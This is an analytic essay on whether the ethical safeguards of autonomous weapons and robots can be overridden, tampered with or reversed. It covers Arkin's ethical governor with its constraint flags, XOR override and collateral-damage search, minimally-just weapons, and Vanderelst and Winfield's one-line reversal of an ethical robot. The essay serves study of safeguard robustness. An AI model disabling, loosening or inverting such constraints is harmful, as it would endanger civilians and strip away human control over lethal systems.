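# Hacking and Overriding the Ethical Safeguards of Autonomous Weapons

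## What does the argument claim?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the 1970s, warships have carried guns that automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles, because sailors could not react in time. Newer autonomous weapons attack targets on land. In July 2026, an experimental Russian drone with its own targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

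Some researchers propose building ethical limits into autonomous weapons so that the machine itself blocks an unlawful attack. The main security objection is that whoever holds the machine can usually change it, including its ethical limits.

Governments have argued for years over what counts as an autonomous weapon, but their tests are now similar. The legal scholar Sari (2026) compares several. The US Department of Defense asks whether a system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The chair of the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) offered nearly the same wording. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under its working draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon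 still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of its targets. The chair later clarified for a United Nations meeting that personnel who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves, but that a system still meets the definition if they name only a class of target and the system decides which members to attack.

A commander may choose "armoured vehicles" as the type of target and leave the machine to select which vehicle to hit, and beside which building. Machine ethics applies to the choices left to the machine.

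### The terms

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act within moral or legal rules by their own computation. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) addresses the engineer's half of the problem, which is how to make sure a machine does what it ought to do once a society has settled what that is. One system it describes holds a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the available action that violates the principles least, given their ranking. Other systems learn their rules from examples of human judgement.

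A built-in ethical constraint is a rule or learned disposition, running on the weapon itself, that blocks attacks judged unlawful or wrong. For example, a drone might find an enemy convoy parked against a hospital wall, calculate that the blast would reach the wards, and hold fire. Critics usually have in mind the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed lethal action before the weapon can carry it out.

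Someone can get past such a constraint by overriding it or by tampering with the device. An override sets the constraint aside through a channel the designers provided for authorised people, as when a commander enters a code permitting a strike that the software has blocked. Tampering means reading, altering or replacing a device's hardware or software without authorisation, as when a militia captures the drone and changes its software.

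Physical access means having the device in hand, with time to open, connect to or modify it, as a mechanic does with a drone left on a workbench overnight.

### The argument in five steps

1. Parts on the weapon carry out the built-in constraint.
2. Someone who holds the weapon can usually read, alter or replace those parts.
3. Weapons do pass into other hands, and their owners hold them from the start.
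4. So nobody can rely on the constraint against whoever holds the weapon.
5. So machine ethics is a poor ground for deploying such weapons.

The argument's first step is hard to deny. People mostly have their own reasons for behaving well, but as Charisi and colleagues point out, an artificial agent gets its motivation from designers, users and regulators. The weapon stores a record of those people's wishes on board, in code or in trained values.

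The second step comes from ordinary computer security. According to the third law in Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security* (2000), owners should stop thinking of a machine as theirs once an attacker gets "unrestricted physical access" to it. The words "unrestricted" in Microsoft's law and "usually" in step 2 are important qualifications. Microsoft was thinking of office machines, which have little tamper resistance (design that makes tampering slow, costly or likely to fail), and a weapon may have a good deal more.

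Ethical software may also be unusually tempting to alter. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned a helpful laboratory robot into a harmful one by changing one line of its program. Winfield later concluded, in the joint paper *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), that when a few lines of code hold a robot's ethical rules, those lines become a "single point of vulnerability".

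### Possession, remote hacking and deception

Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, makes the published argument closest to the last two steps, but starts from what the software would have to do to act ethically. A weapon would have to represent the facts of a situation and then work out which of them matter, a task philosophers call the frame problem. Any program able to do both would be enormously complex, and complex programs have more bugs, which hackers exploit. On this view, making a weapon more ethically capable also makes it easier to hijack.

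That argument is about remote hacking, meaning intrusion through a communications link by someone who never touches the machine. Klincewicz accepts this when he considers closing the "communication gateway" altogether, which he says would make even a weapon full of bugs unhackable but would also reduce it to a fire-and-forget device of limited use. Closing the gateway would not stop an enemy who has physical possession of the weapon. The argument from possession also doesn't depend on complexity. Even a short, flawless, thoroughly tested constraint is a set of stored instructions that the person holding the weapon can try to change.

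Remote hacking and possession also differ in scale. An intruder with a route into one networked weapon may be able to reach hundreds in an afternoon, while someone who captures a drone gets only that drone and whatever they can learn from it about the others.

Deceiving a weapon's sensors is different from hacking it. If someone paints a red cross on the roof of an ammunition store, the weapon may hold fire because its constraint has worked as designed, but on false information. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Winfield distinguishes a robot that has been "gamed", or tricked, from one that has been hacked, and considers hacking more serious. Charisi and colleagues make a similar distinction and note that manipulating a system through interaction may take no technical knowledge. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversation. Users trained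 it to make morally questionable statements, and it went offline 16 hours after its launch in March 2016. The distinction is less clear for systems like Tay that keep learning in use, because deception can have a lasting effect on how they behave. This does not apply to a weapon whose software stays fixed after delivery.

Better sensors help against deception, and a well-protected link or radio silence helps against remote intrusion. These defenses do little against possession, so possession needs a separate argument.

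### Who holds the weapon

Security engineers begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and with what access, skill, time and aim. Attackers who possess the weapon all have the same access, but they differ greatly in skill, time and aim. Nobody has measured their skill or patience, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Holder | Likely skill | Likely time | Likely aim |
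|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing enemy | High if a state laboratory gets the weapon, modest in a front-line unit | Months or years, perhaps with several specimens | Learn how to defeat the weapon; copy it; use it |
| Thief or armed group | Low to moderate, unless it can hire help | Weeks or months, less if the owner is searching | Use it or sell it |
| Insider or maintainer | Moderate to high, with manuals and legitimate credentials | Short spells, often repeated | Money, sabotage or conviction; sometimes just getting a balky machine to work |
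| Owning state | High, and it can give the manufacturer orders | No limit | Freedom to attack what the constraint blocks |
| Manufacturer | Highest, since it knows the design | The whole of development, then every update | Please the customer, cut costs or obey its government |

The last two rows matter at least as much as the first two, which discussions of tampering tend to focus on. An owner does not need to capture the weapon before tampering with it. Charisi and colleagues put the military and governments first in their list of those who might deliberately build malevolent AI, ahead of criminals, doomsday cults and others. Vanderelst and Winfield, writing about robots in general, worry about "unscrupulous manufacturers" as well as hackers.

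For the state that owns the weapon, there is almost no difference between overriding an ethical constraint and tampering with it. Tampering means changing the weapon without authorisation, and the state is the body that authorises changes. A defence ministry that orders its engineers to remove the constraint does not have to defeat the protections against tampering, although it may be breaking the law. The ministry may also have commissioned those protections, and it can ask for ones it is able to turn off.

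The maintainer's row rests on another old Microsoft rule, that "a computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy". A later Microsoft list, *The immutable laws of security*, warns that users work around any security measure that gets in the way of their job. If a drone keeps aborting missions for what look like silly reasons, its ground crew has a motive to stop it from doing so, even if no one in the crew is acting in bad faith.

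### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose one of these holders sets to work. Four different things may come of it, and news reports often run them together as "hacking".

Reading means accessing the software or data and understanding it. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted, readable object-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. They could learn what the drone looked for, but they had not altered a working weapon, since the drone had already exploded.

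Copying means building another weapon from what can be learned from the first. Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, remarks that the loss of a robot matters more when it reaches an enemy "who can study and copy it". This case is awkward for machine ethics because the enemy can leave the ethical constraint out of the copy, even if the constraint in the original remains intact.

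Reuse means operating the captured weapon as it is. An enemy attack on the troops who used to own the weapon can be lawful, and a constraint based only on the law of war would allow it. The former owner may therefore lose soldiers as well as the weapon, even if the ethical constraint still works.

Removing the constraint means the weapon still moves, finds targets and fires, but no longer blocks the attacks it used to block. Only this outcome bears directly on step 4. Removal can be easier than reading, because a person can delete or replace the constraint without understanding it, but it can also be harder, because whatever remains must still work as a weapon.

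Evidence for one outcome is therefore weak evidence for another. To argue that hackers will hijack autonomous weapons, Klincewicz cites militants in Iraq who "regularly hacked" American Predator drones. By his own account, the militants got recordings of the camera feeds. That is a security failure, but it falls well short of changing what an aircraft will attack.

### The gap before the last step

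Even if the first four steps are right and a determined person who has the weapon can remove its ethical constraint, it does not follow that machine ethics is a poor reason to deploy it.

An ethical constraint on a weapon may work very well for a holder who wants it, even if it fails against a hostile one. As Klincewicz summarises it, the case for the ethical governor is about preventing the war crimes and friendly-fire deaths caused by soldiers who are disturbed, exhausted or acting outside the chain of command. An army that fits a governor for that purpose has no reason to remove it. Similarly, a lorry's speed limiter still works for firms that leave it connected, even though a mechanic can disconnect it.

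Getting to the fifth step takes a further premise about quantities. Let *p* be the share of deployed weapons whose constraint somebody strips out. Let *H* be the extra harm each of those does compared with the soldiers it replaced, and *B* the harm that each intact weapon avoids by the same comparison. On these terms, machine ethics fails as a ground for deployment when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If a stripped weapon does a hundred times as much harm as an intact one prevents, the constraint has to survive in about 99 weapons out of 100 for deployment to break even. If the two amounts are equal, it has to survive in half of them. The first four steps show only that *p* is above zero. Klincewicz assumes that a hacked weapon does much more harm than an intact one prevents, and concedes in a note that this claim needs a more rigorous defence than his paper gives.

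The comparison also changes if the alternative is a weapon that never had a constraint, rather than human soldiers. Removing the constraint then seems to leave the world no worse than before it was added. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt even this, because a robot needs to understand people well to protect them, and the same understanding can be used to harm them.

One can also accept the conclusion without relying on the argument. Fleischman wants computer scientists to condemn the ethical governor because he thinks no formal system could capture moral reasoning in the changing conditions of combat. If he is right, the governor would be a poor reason to deploy even a weapon that no one could tamper with.

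Vanderelst and Winfield reach a different conclusion. They hold that anyone can easily turn an ethical robot into an unethical one, but they still favour building ethical robots as a pragmatic way to prevent some harms. They make this conditional on a governance framework backed by legislation, since without one they expect ethical robots to increase the risk of misuse. Their position is consistent, because step 5 concerns the reason for deploying a weapon. A government could decide that built-in ethics is no reason to deploy an autonomous weapon, deploy it for another reason, and still want the ethical constraint.

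## How does an ethical constraint work inside a weapon?

An ethical constraint is easier or harder to remove depending on how engineers build it and connect it to the rest of the weapon. The best-documented design is Arkin's ethical governor. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. The grant paid for a design, a prototype and a survey of attitudes to armed robots. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

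Arkin's "ethical governor" is named after James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which kept the machine running within safe bounds. Arkin's is meant to keep a weapon within the laws of war and its rules of engagement, which are a military's instructions on when its members may shoot.

### From a proposed attack to permission to fire

A part of the software called the behavioural controller proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a group of vehicles. The governor, which does not pick targets itself, sits between that controller and the actuators, the hardware that aims and releases weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes what happens next.

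First, the governor gathers evidence from sensor data, details of the target and the proposed action, and mission information such as the boundaries of the "kill zones" where the weapon may attack. It turns this evidence into short statements, for example that the target is in a kill zone or near a medical facility, and puts them on a shared list called the evidence blackboard. The software rebuilds the list each time it evaluates a proposed attack, so whether the attack is allowed can change from one moment to the next.

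Then the governor retrieves its constraints from memory. These are prohibitions, which describe attacks the weapon must not make, and obligations, which describe attacks its orders require. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Each constraint is a record containing a logical formula, a plain-language description, the rule's source, and a flag marking the constraint as active or inactive. The governor ignores inactive constraints.

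A component called the constraint interpreter tests the active formulas against the evidence. Let *D* mean that the weapon has identified the target with enough certainty, let *F*₁ to *F*ₙ be the active prohibitions, and let *O*₁ to *O*ₘ be the active obligations. The attack passes this stage only if the following is true:

*D* and (not *F*₁) and … and (not *F*ₙ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₘ)

The weapon can attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. A single applicable prohibition stops the attack, however many obligations require it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan want every lethal action to be obligatory as well as permissible because this makes it easier to say who is responsible for it.

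A weapon that lost all the obligations in its memory therefore could not fire at all, but if it lost its prohibitions instead, it could attack anything its orders cover.

If an attack passes, the next step is to search for a proportionate way to carry it out, as described below. The last component, the lethality permitter, is a gate between the controller and the actuators. It stays shut if the attack fails any test, and the governor reports the broken rule to the planning software and the operator so that they can change the plan.

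### The cemetery example

In one simulated test, a drone with authority to attack enemy troops inside kill zones flew a set route and came across enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The team took the scenario from a September 2006 Associated Press story about the US military's decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

The relevant constraint prohibits attacking cultural property, which includes the cemetery. Its formula is true when the weapon has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The middle column below shows the test as the team ran it, and the right-hand column shows what the same algorithm would do if the constraint's flag were inactive.

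| Stage | Constraint active | Constraint inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Fire on the group | Fire on the group |
| Evidence | Target identified, in a kill zone, near a cultural landmark | The same |
| Constraints retrieved | Include the ban on attacking cultural property | Leave it out |
| Prohibitions | One is true | None is true |
| Obligations | Not reached | One is true, since the orders are to attack enemy groups in the zone |
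| Result | The gate stays shut and the operator learns why | The attack goes ahead if the search finds a proportionate way to make it |

When the flag is inactive, the drone's sensors still work and the blackboard still lists the landmark, but no active rule refers to it. The flag exists so that planners can keep a library of rules and activate those that suit a mission. The software can also use it to record an operator's override.

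### The search for a proportionate attack

An attack can avoid every prohibited place and still do too much harm for what it achieves. The governor therefore includes a collateral damage estimator. This follows a principle of the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that attackers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them.

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon on board and works through the positions from which the drone could release it and still destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the damage from each of the others, and keeps the least harmful. If the damage is still too high for a target of that importance, or if no position is lawful, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

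The prototype rated the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. At level 1 it allowed no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, at levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and at level 5 a high amount. The team made up these limits for the demonstration.

In another test, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. The search ruled out a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital. It chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor allowed the attack. The prohibition protected the hospital absolutely, while harm to the people in the taxi was only weighed against the value of the target. Whoever sets the necessity level could therefore permit far more civilian harm by raising it from 2 to 5, without changing any prohibition.

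### Who can override the governor

Arkin's team also designed a responsibility advisor, software that shows people what they are answerable for when they use the weapon. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and chooses a mission that a commander has approved. The operator accepts the mission's obligations one by one, each shown with relevant cases from the news, and reviews any prohibitions that have changed since their training. They then type their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

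The governor's rules change routinely. The rules of engagement for a particular mission are stored in short-term memory. The laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them there requires special "two-key" permission.

People can also overrule the governor during a mission. A negative override stops an attack that the governor has allowed. Arkin compared it to "a big red button" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. A single operator can use it immediately, without reading an explanation.

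A positive override allows an attack that the governor has blocked, and the process is deliberately slow. The advisor lists each prohibition the attack would break and explains why, citing the relevant law if the operator asks. The operator must acknowledge each violation separately. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then authorise the attack with separate codes. The software records the override and notifies military lawyers, and the design also calls for a message to international authorities. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from carrying out illegal attacks.

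In the software, both overrides come down to the same operation. Permission to fire is a single value, true or false, and an override reverses it:

*final permission* = *governor's permission* XOR *override*

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. An override therefore reverses the governor's decision, whether that decision was to permit fire or forbid it. Only the procedure around the formula makes it easy to stop an attack and hard to release one. Taken literally, the formula also has a dangerous flaw. If an operator stops an attack and the governor then switches from permitting fire to forbidding it while the override is still in place, the result flips back to permission to fire, unless the two-person check catches it.

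Arkin and colleagues let only humans override the governor. Following Walzer, they think an "imminent catastrophe" might justify breaking the laws of war, but that whoever breaks them must accept the guilt. They do not trust a machine to set aside its own rules, because it would then be unclear who was responsible. Once people have overridden the governor, they no longer class the weapon as an autonomous robot but as an extension of the soldier, who takes all the responsibility.

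However, they generally advise against using the positive override, and say "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". Without it, the system could err only by failing to fire.

The team tested the advisor on only two missions, with an experimenter playing an untrained user. One mission was based on the cemetery and the other on footage of an Apache helicopter whose pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. The team left for later experiments whether such warnings make soldiers more likely to obey the law.

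Even if they do, the warnings and codes restrain only people who go through the official channel, which tampering bypasses.

### A part that engineers can add or remove

Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component". It needs little interaction with the rest of the planning software, and engineers could fit it to robots with simpler control systems. A separate component is easier to inspect and test than ethical rules scattered through a whole program, but the separation also means that the rest of the weapon can work without the governor. In the simulated tests, the controller attacked every enemy target it identified unless the governor stopped it.

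Arkin did not intend the governor to be the only safeguard. The full design also puts ethical limits into the controller itself, and adds an "ethical adaptor" that restricts the weapon after it has caused unexpected harm. After each attack, the adaptor compares the estimated damage with what the weapon and nearby troops can observe. If the result is bad enough, it adds to a running score that the team calls guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The amount added is

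*guilt* = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

where *β* combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties and excessive damage to civilian buildings, *θ* is a threshold set before the mission, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. As the score rises, the adaptor disables the weapons on board, beginning with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it disables all of them until people have reviewed what happened.

The adaptor would leave some restraint in place if someone removed the governor, but its settings are adjustable too. The designers lower the setting *a* for more important missions, so the same civilian deaths add less guilt. A commander may set the maximum score, and operators may be able to override the lockout if they accept responsibility.

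Arkin's design lets authorised people loosen its limits by deactivating a prohibition, raising the necessity level or overriding the governor's answer. Each has a legitimate use, and without any of them the weapon's owners could not adapt it to a new mission or correct it when it was wrong. But a person who gains the right authority, or successfully impersonates someone who has it, can also loosen the limits without breaking any of the software.

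### Simulation and target recognition

The prototypes ran in MissionLab, a simulator for planning robot missions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary" and said it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. The remaining problems included turning the laws of war into a form machines can use and telling combatants from civilians.

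A serious problem for the governor is that it relies on the weapon to recognize what is in front of it. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a weapon could identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, though they acknowledged that the technology of the time couldn't do this in most situations. If the weapon is unsure about a target, the governor blocks the attack. But if the weapon confidently identifies some fighters and fails to detect that they are standing in a cemetery, the governor receives no information about a landmark. It then finds that the prohibition doesn't apply, and the attack can go ahead even though nobody has tampered with anything. Klincewicz also expects ethical software to become unmanageably complex at this recognition stage.

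Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but recognising objects is only part of the task. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses weapons with built-in limits on offensive use and lists the ethical governor as an earlier proposal. It says the main unsolved challenge is turning constraints into signals that can determine what the weapon does.

### Minimally-just weapons

In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott regard Arkin's governor as probably the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" machine, one that reasons about everything it may and must do. They think this approach is too hard and too prone to error, so they propose a much simpler "minimally-just" weapon with a short list of what it must not hit, such as anything bearing a Red Cross symbol, protected sites and people showing basic signs of surrender.

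People would choose the target and send its details to the weapon as usual. As the weapon approached, its onboard image recognition would look for protected objects or behaviour in the target area. If it detected something protected that was not in the target data, the weapon would abort. It would not have to weigh civilian deaths against military gain or work out whether its orders required an attack. Scholz and Galliott extend the idea to guns that would not fire at people when held by an unauthorised user, much like the gun-locking AI that the logician Selmer Bringsjord proposed.

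Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which militaries committed to the law harmed civilians, the vast majority through human error. In 2015, for example, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that had reported its location and was on the military's own No Strike List. An automatic abort might have helped, but only if the weapon could recognise the hospital. Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured emblem may not stand out to an infrared sensor. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest emblems that work across several frequencies, and consider encrypting and authenticating the emblems' signals to reduce misuse.

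The smaller design can also be bypassed legitimately. To stop enemies from sheltering behind false emblems, Scholz and Galliott have the weapon respond only to *unexpected* protected objects. Targeting staff who know about a false emblem can record it beforehand so that the strike can proceed. But staff could also switch off a real hospital's protection by listing its emblem as expected. The missile would then hit the hospital, although the system would log the staff's decision for later review.

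Scholz and Galliott consider countermeasures, mainly attempts by enemies to damage the weapon's sensor or deceive its recognition software. They want to share the code and data openly so that many people can test and harden them. This would probably help against deception, but not against someone who possesses the weapon.

Without its constraint, a minimally-just weapon would be a conventional guided weapon that strikes the target people gave it, whereas Arkin's simulated drone without its governor would choose its own targets and attack every enemy it identifies. Removing the minimally-just weapon's smaller constraint may therefore do less damage, though that constraint also does less when it works.

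### Do any weapons in use have such a constraint?

No weapon fielded in 2025 or 2026 is clearly known to have a built-in ethical constraint. One may exist, since armies rarely publish their targeting software.

Some autonomous weapons have limits on where they can attack or what kinds of object they can target. These limits can protect civilians, and Arkin's prototype treated the edge of the mission area as one of its prohibitions. But a weapon with only these limits cannot block an unlawful attack on a permitted type of target inside the permitted area. A drone set to attack lorries in a certain valley would still hit a lorry full of refugees there.

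*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. People chose the area, but by Kokhanovskyy's description the drones would not spare anyone inside it. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack worked in a similar way. Operators programmed it to fly towards the area, and its onboard AI reportedly chose what to hit (Rosenquist, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Are a Global Threat to Civilians and Require International Cooperation*).

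Athena AI, an Australian system whose developers drew on Scholz and Galliott's work, may be the closest thing on the market to a minimally-just weapon. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) explains that it recognises civilians, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender. Lawyers, ethicists and other specialists helped write a 70-page legal and ethical framework for it, which the team reviews every six months. But Athena AI alerts a human operator that a person or object is off limits and leaves the decision to the operator, who can ignore the alert without hacking the system.

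The system has since come closer to controlling weapons. Athena AI's co-founder, Stephen Bornstein, said in an interview for Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that it enables a "wave-off" if, for example, a civilian enters the strike radius, though human authorisation remains essential. He also said that Australian government scientists had tested it in a targeting exercise and found that it made decisions faster and more lawful. Bornstein's company sells the system, and he named no weapon in service that aborts attacks this way.

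Other products work earlier, while people are still planning a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the software company Palantir that makes operators check for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. The check runs in the planning software, so someone who later captured the weapon would find no such constraint on board to remove.

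There is also little sign that the US military adopted Arkin's governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project and did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since started a related programme, described in its *ASIMOV*, to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven research contracts for this work. The programme is not developing autonomous systems or the algorithms for them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*.

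Researchers still build on the governor. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces a line of work from Arkin to newer systems that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules. It proposes judging a machine's behaviour over time, whereas the governor judges individual actions or short plans. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) also combines learning with rules, but it is designed for robots that handle objects rather than for weapons.

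## How much must change to reverse an ethical robot?

Reversing a machine's ethical constraint makes it use its predictions of harm to cause harm, whereas deleting the constraint only removes its restraint. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of a helpful robot's code to find out how hard reversal is, and theirs is still the main experiment on the question.

"The Dark Side of Ethical Robots" starts with an imaginary shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of two cups and you bet on which. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. It points to the right cup and stops you if you reach for the wrong one.

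### The experiment

For the laboratory version, Vanderelst and Winfield used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. A red Nao played the human and a blue one played Walter. Two marked spots on the floor served as response buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. One button was correct and the other carried a penalty. At the start of each trial, the blue robot received the right answer, and the red robot set off towards a button the experimenters had chosen, sometimes the wrong one.

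The blue robot could do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or stay where it was and point to the left or right button. About once a second, software that Vanderelst and Winfield call the Ethical Layer generated these five options, then predicted and evaluated the result of each.

The software used simple rules to predict each robot's final position under each action. It inferred which button the red robot was heading for from its direction of travel, and assumed that the red robot would change course if the blue robot pointed to the other button. If the two robots' paths would bring them within half a metre of each other, it assumed they would stop there, because both had obstacle avoidance.

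The evaluation step then turned each position into a score:

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance in metres between a robot's final position and the wrong button. The score *q* is close to 0 at the wrong button, 0.5 at 25 cm, and close to 1 beyond about 75 cm. The software calculated *q* for both robots, and a single line of code determined which score counted. The blue robot then carried out the highest-scoring action if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

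Vanderelst and Winfield ran three versions of that line. They plotted three replications of each situation, with the rest of the program unchanged.

| Version | What it maximises | If the human heads for the correct button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's *q* | Does nothing, and the human wins | Points to the correct button, and the human switches and wins |
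| Competitive | Its own *q* | Walks to the correct button and blocks the human | Walks to the correct button while the human goes on to the wrong one |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's *q* | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches and loses | Does nothing, and the human loses |

The competitive robot ignores the human's score and blocks the human only when it happens to be in the way. The aggressive robot never goes to the correct button because it gets no credit for winning.

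### The effect of a minus sign

If the red robot is walking towards the wrong button and the buttons are a metre apart (a distance chosen to keep the sums easy), three of the blue robot's options score as follows.

| Blue robot's action | Where the red robot ends up | *d* | Ethical score | Aggressive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the correct button | On the correct button | 1 m | 0.999 | −0.999 |
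| Stands on the wrong button | Half a metre short of it | 0.5 m | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Does nothing | On the wrong button | 0 m | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The ethical robot points because 0.999 is the highest score in its column, while the aggressive robot does nothing because −0.08 is the highest in its column. The minus sign reverses the ranking, although the robot has the same options and makes the same predictions. The gap between the best and worst scores is also the same size, so the aggressive robot passes the 0.2 threshold for intervening just as easily.

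### Why so little is enough

Avoiding harm and causing it require the same ability to predict it. To help you, Walter needs to know where the ball is, which cup you are about to choose, that you dislike losing, and that you tend to take its advice. An assistant working for the swindler would need the same information. Vanderelst and Winfield describe this as "the same cognitive machinery" and call their result "hardly surprising".

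The blue robot had no goal of its own at the start of a trial, and without the Ethical Layer it would not have moved. The software for helping the red robot included everything the blue robot needed to mislead it. To make a robot without that layer aggressive, someone would first have had to write the prediction software.

Other ethical robots are built similarly. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes an earlier one that stops a second robot from wandering into a danger zone representing a hole in the pavement. The ethical robot can simulate about 30 actions every half second, rates the danger of each outcome from 0 to 10, and picks the least dangerous action. If it picked the most dangerous instead, it would presumably herd people towards the hole.

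Reversal may not require an attacker. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) judged the sense of ethics of a related robot, which Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, to be "extremely fragile". A typo could completely reverse the robot's priorities and still leave a program that runs.

The collateral damage estimator is the part of Arkin's governor most like the blue robot's Ethical Layer, since it also predicts the harm from several options and ranks them. If someone reversed that ranking, the release point predicted to do the most damage would rank first. The shared-ability argument also applies to the simpler minimally-just weapon, because software that recognises protected symbols so the weapon can avoid them can be used to find them.

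But most people who tamper with a weapon don't need to reverse its ethics. An army that wants to hit a target the governor has blocked only has to disable or override the governor. Reversal would appeal mainly to someone whose aim was to attack protected people and places. Such attackers exist, but they are probably a small share of the people who might get hold of a weapon. Still, a weapon that sought out hospitals would be worse than one that merely failed to spare them.

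The argument is therefore weaker for weapons than for the robots Vanderelst and Winfield had in mind. They say that hackers would find it "far more challenging" to weaponise a driverless car that had no explicit ethics. Whether or not that is true of cars, an armed drone can kill people without any ethical software, although the software can help a hijacker choose victims more precisely.

### A single point of vulnerability

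Winfield later remarked that a few lines of ethical rules become a single point of vulnerability. If all of a robot's ethics sits in a few lines, an attacker has very little to change, and Winfield notes in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* that the experiment altered less than one full line. He concedes that any robot can be hacked, but thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because corrupted ethical rules could do so much damage.

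The experiment supports the claim that an ethical robot is easy to reverse, at least for this robot. It does not show that ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable", because Vanderelst and Winfield, who use that phrase, did not try to corrupt a comparable robot without ethical rules. Many ordinary machines also depend on a few critical lines of code, and a small change to a car's braking software could kill people.

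There are also good reasons to keep the rules together. Charisi and colleagues want regulators to be able to read a robot's ethical rules, perhaps in a standard markup language made for the purpose, and check them before certifying the robot. They add that the file would need protection from hackers. A hacker who got access to it could read it as easily as an inspector could.

Commenters on a blog post about Vanderelst and Winfield's work questioned whether the rules had to be in one place. One suggested several separate checks, including a processor wired directly to the motors that would shut them down if it predicted harm to a human. An attacker would then have to change more than one thing. Another commenter pointed out that the failure of one design doesn't prove that every design will fail.

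Vanderelst and Winfield also worry that a user or support engineer might adjust a robot's settings and move it outside its "ethical envelope", by mistake or on purpose. They recommend hard-coding the rules where neither can reach them. This advice would be difficult to follow with a weapon like Arkin's, whose planners have to change its rules from one mission to the next.

### Law as well as engineering

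Vanderelst and Winfield considered technical defences, such as encrypting the rules or having the robot check them against a secure server, but thought these were unlikely to stop the most determined hackers, especially ones willing to steal the keys. They concluded that engineers alone cannot keep a robot's ethics secure, and that governments will have to regulate and legislate. In their view, robots are tools, and people remain responsible for how robots behave.

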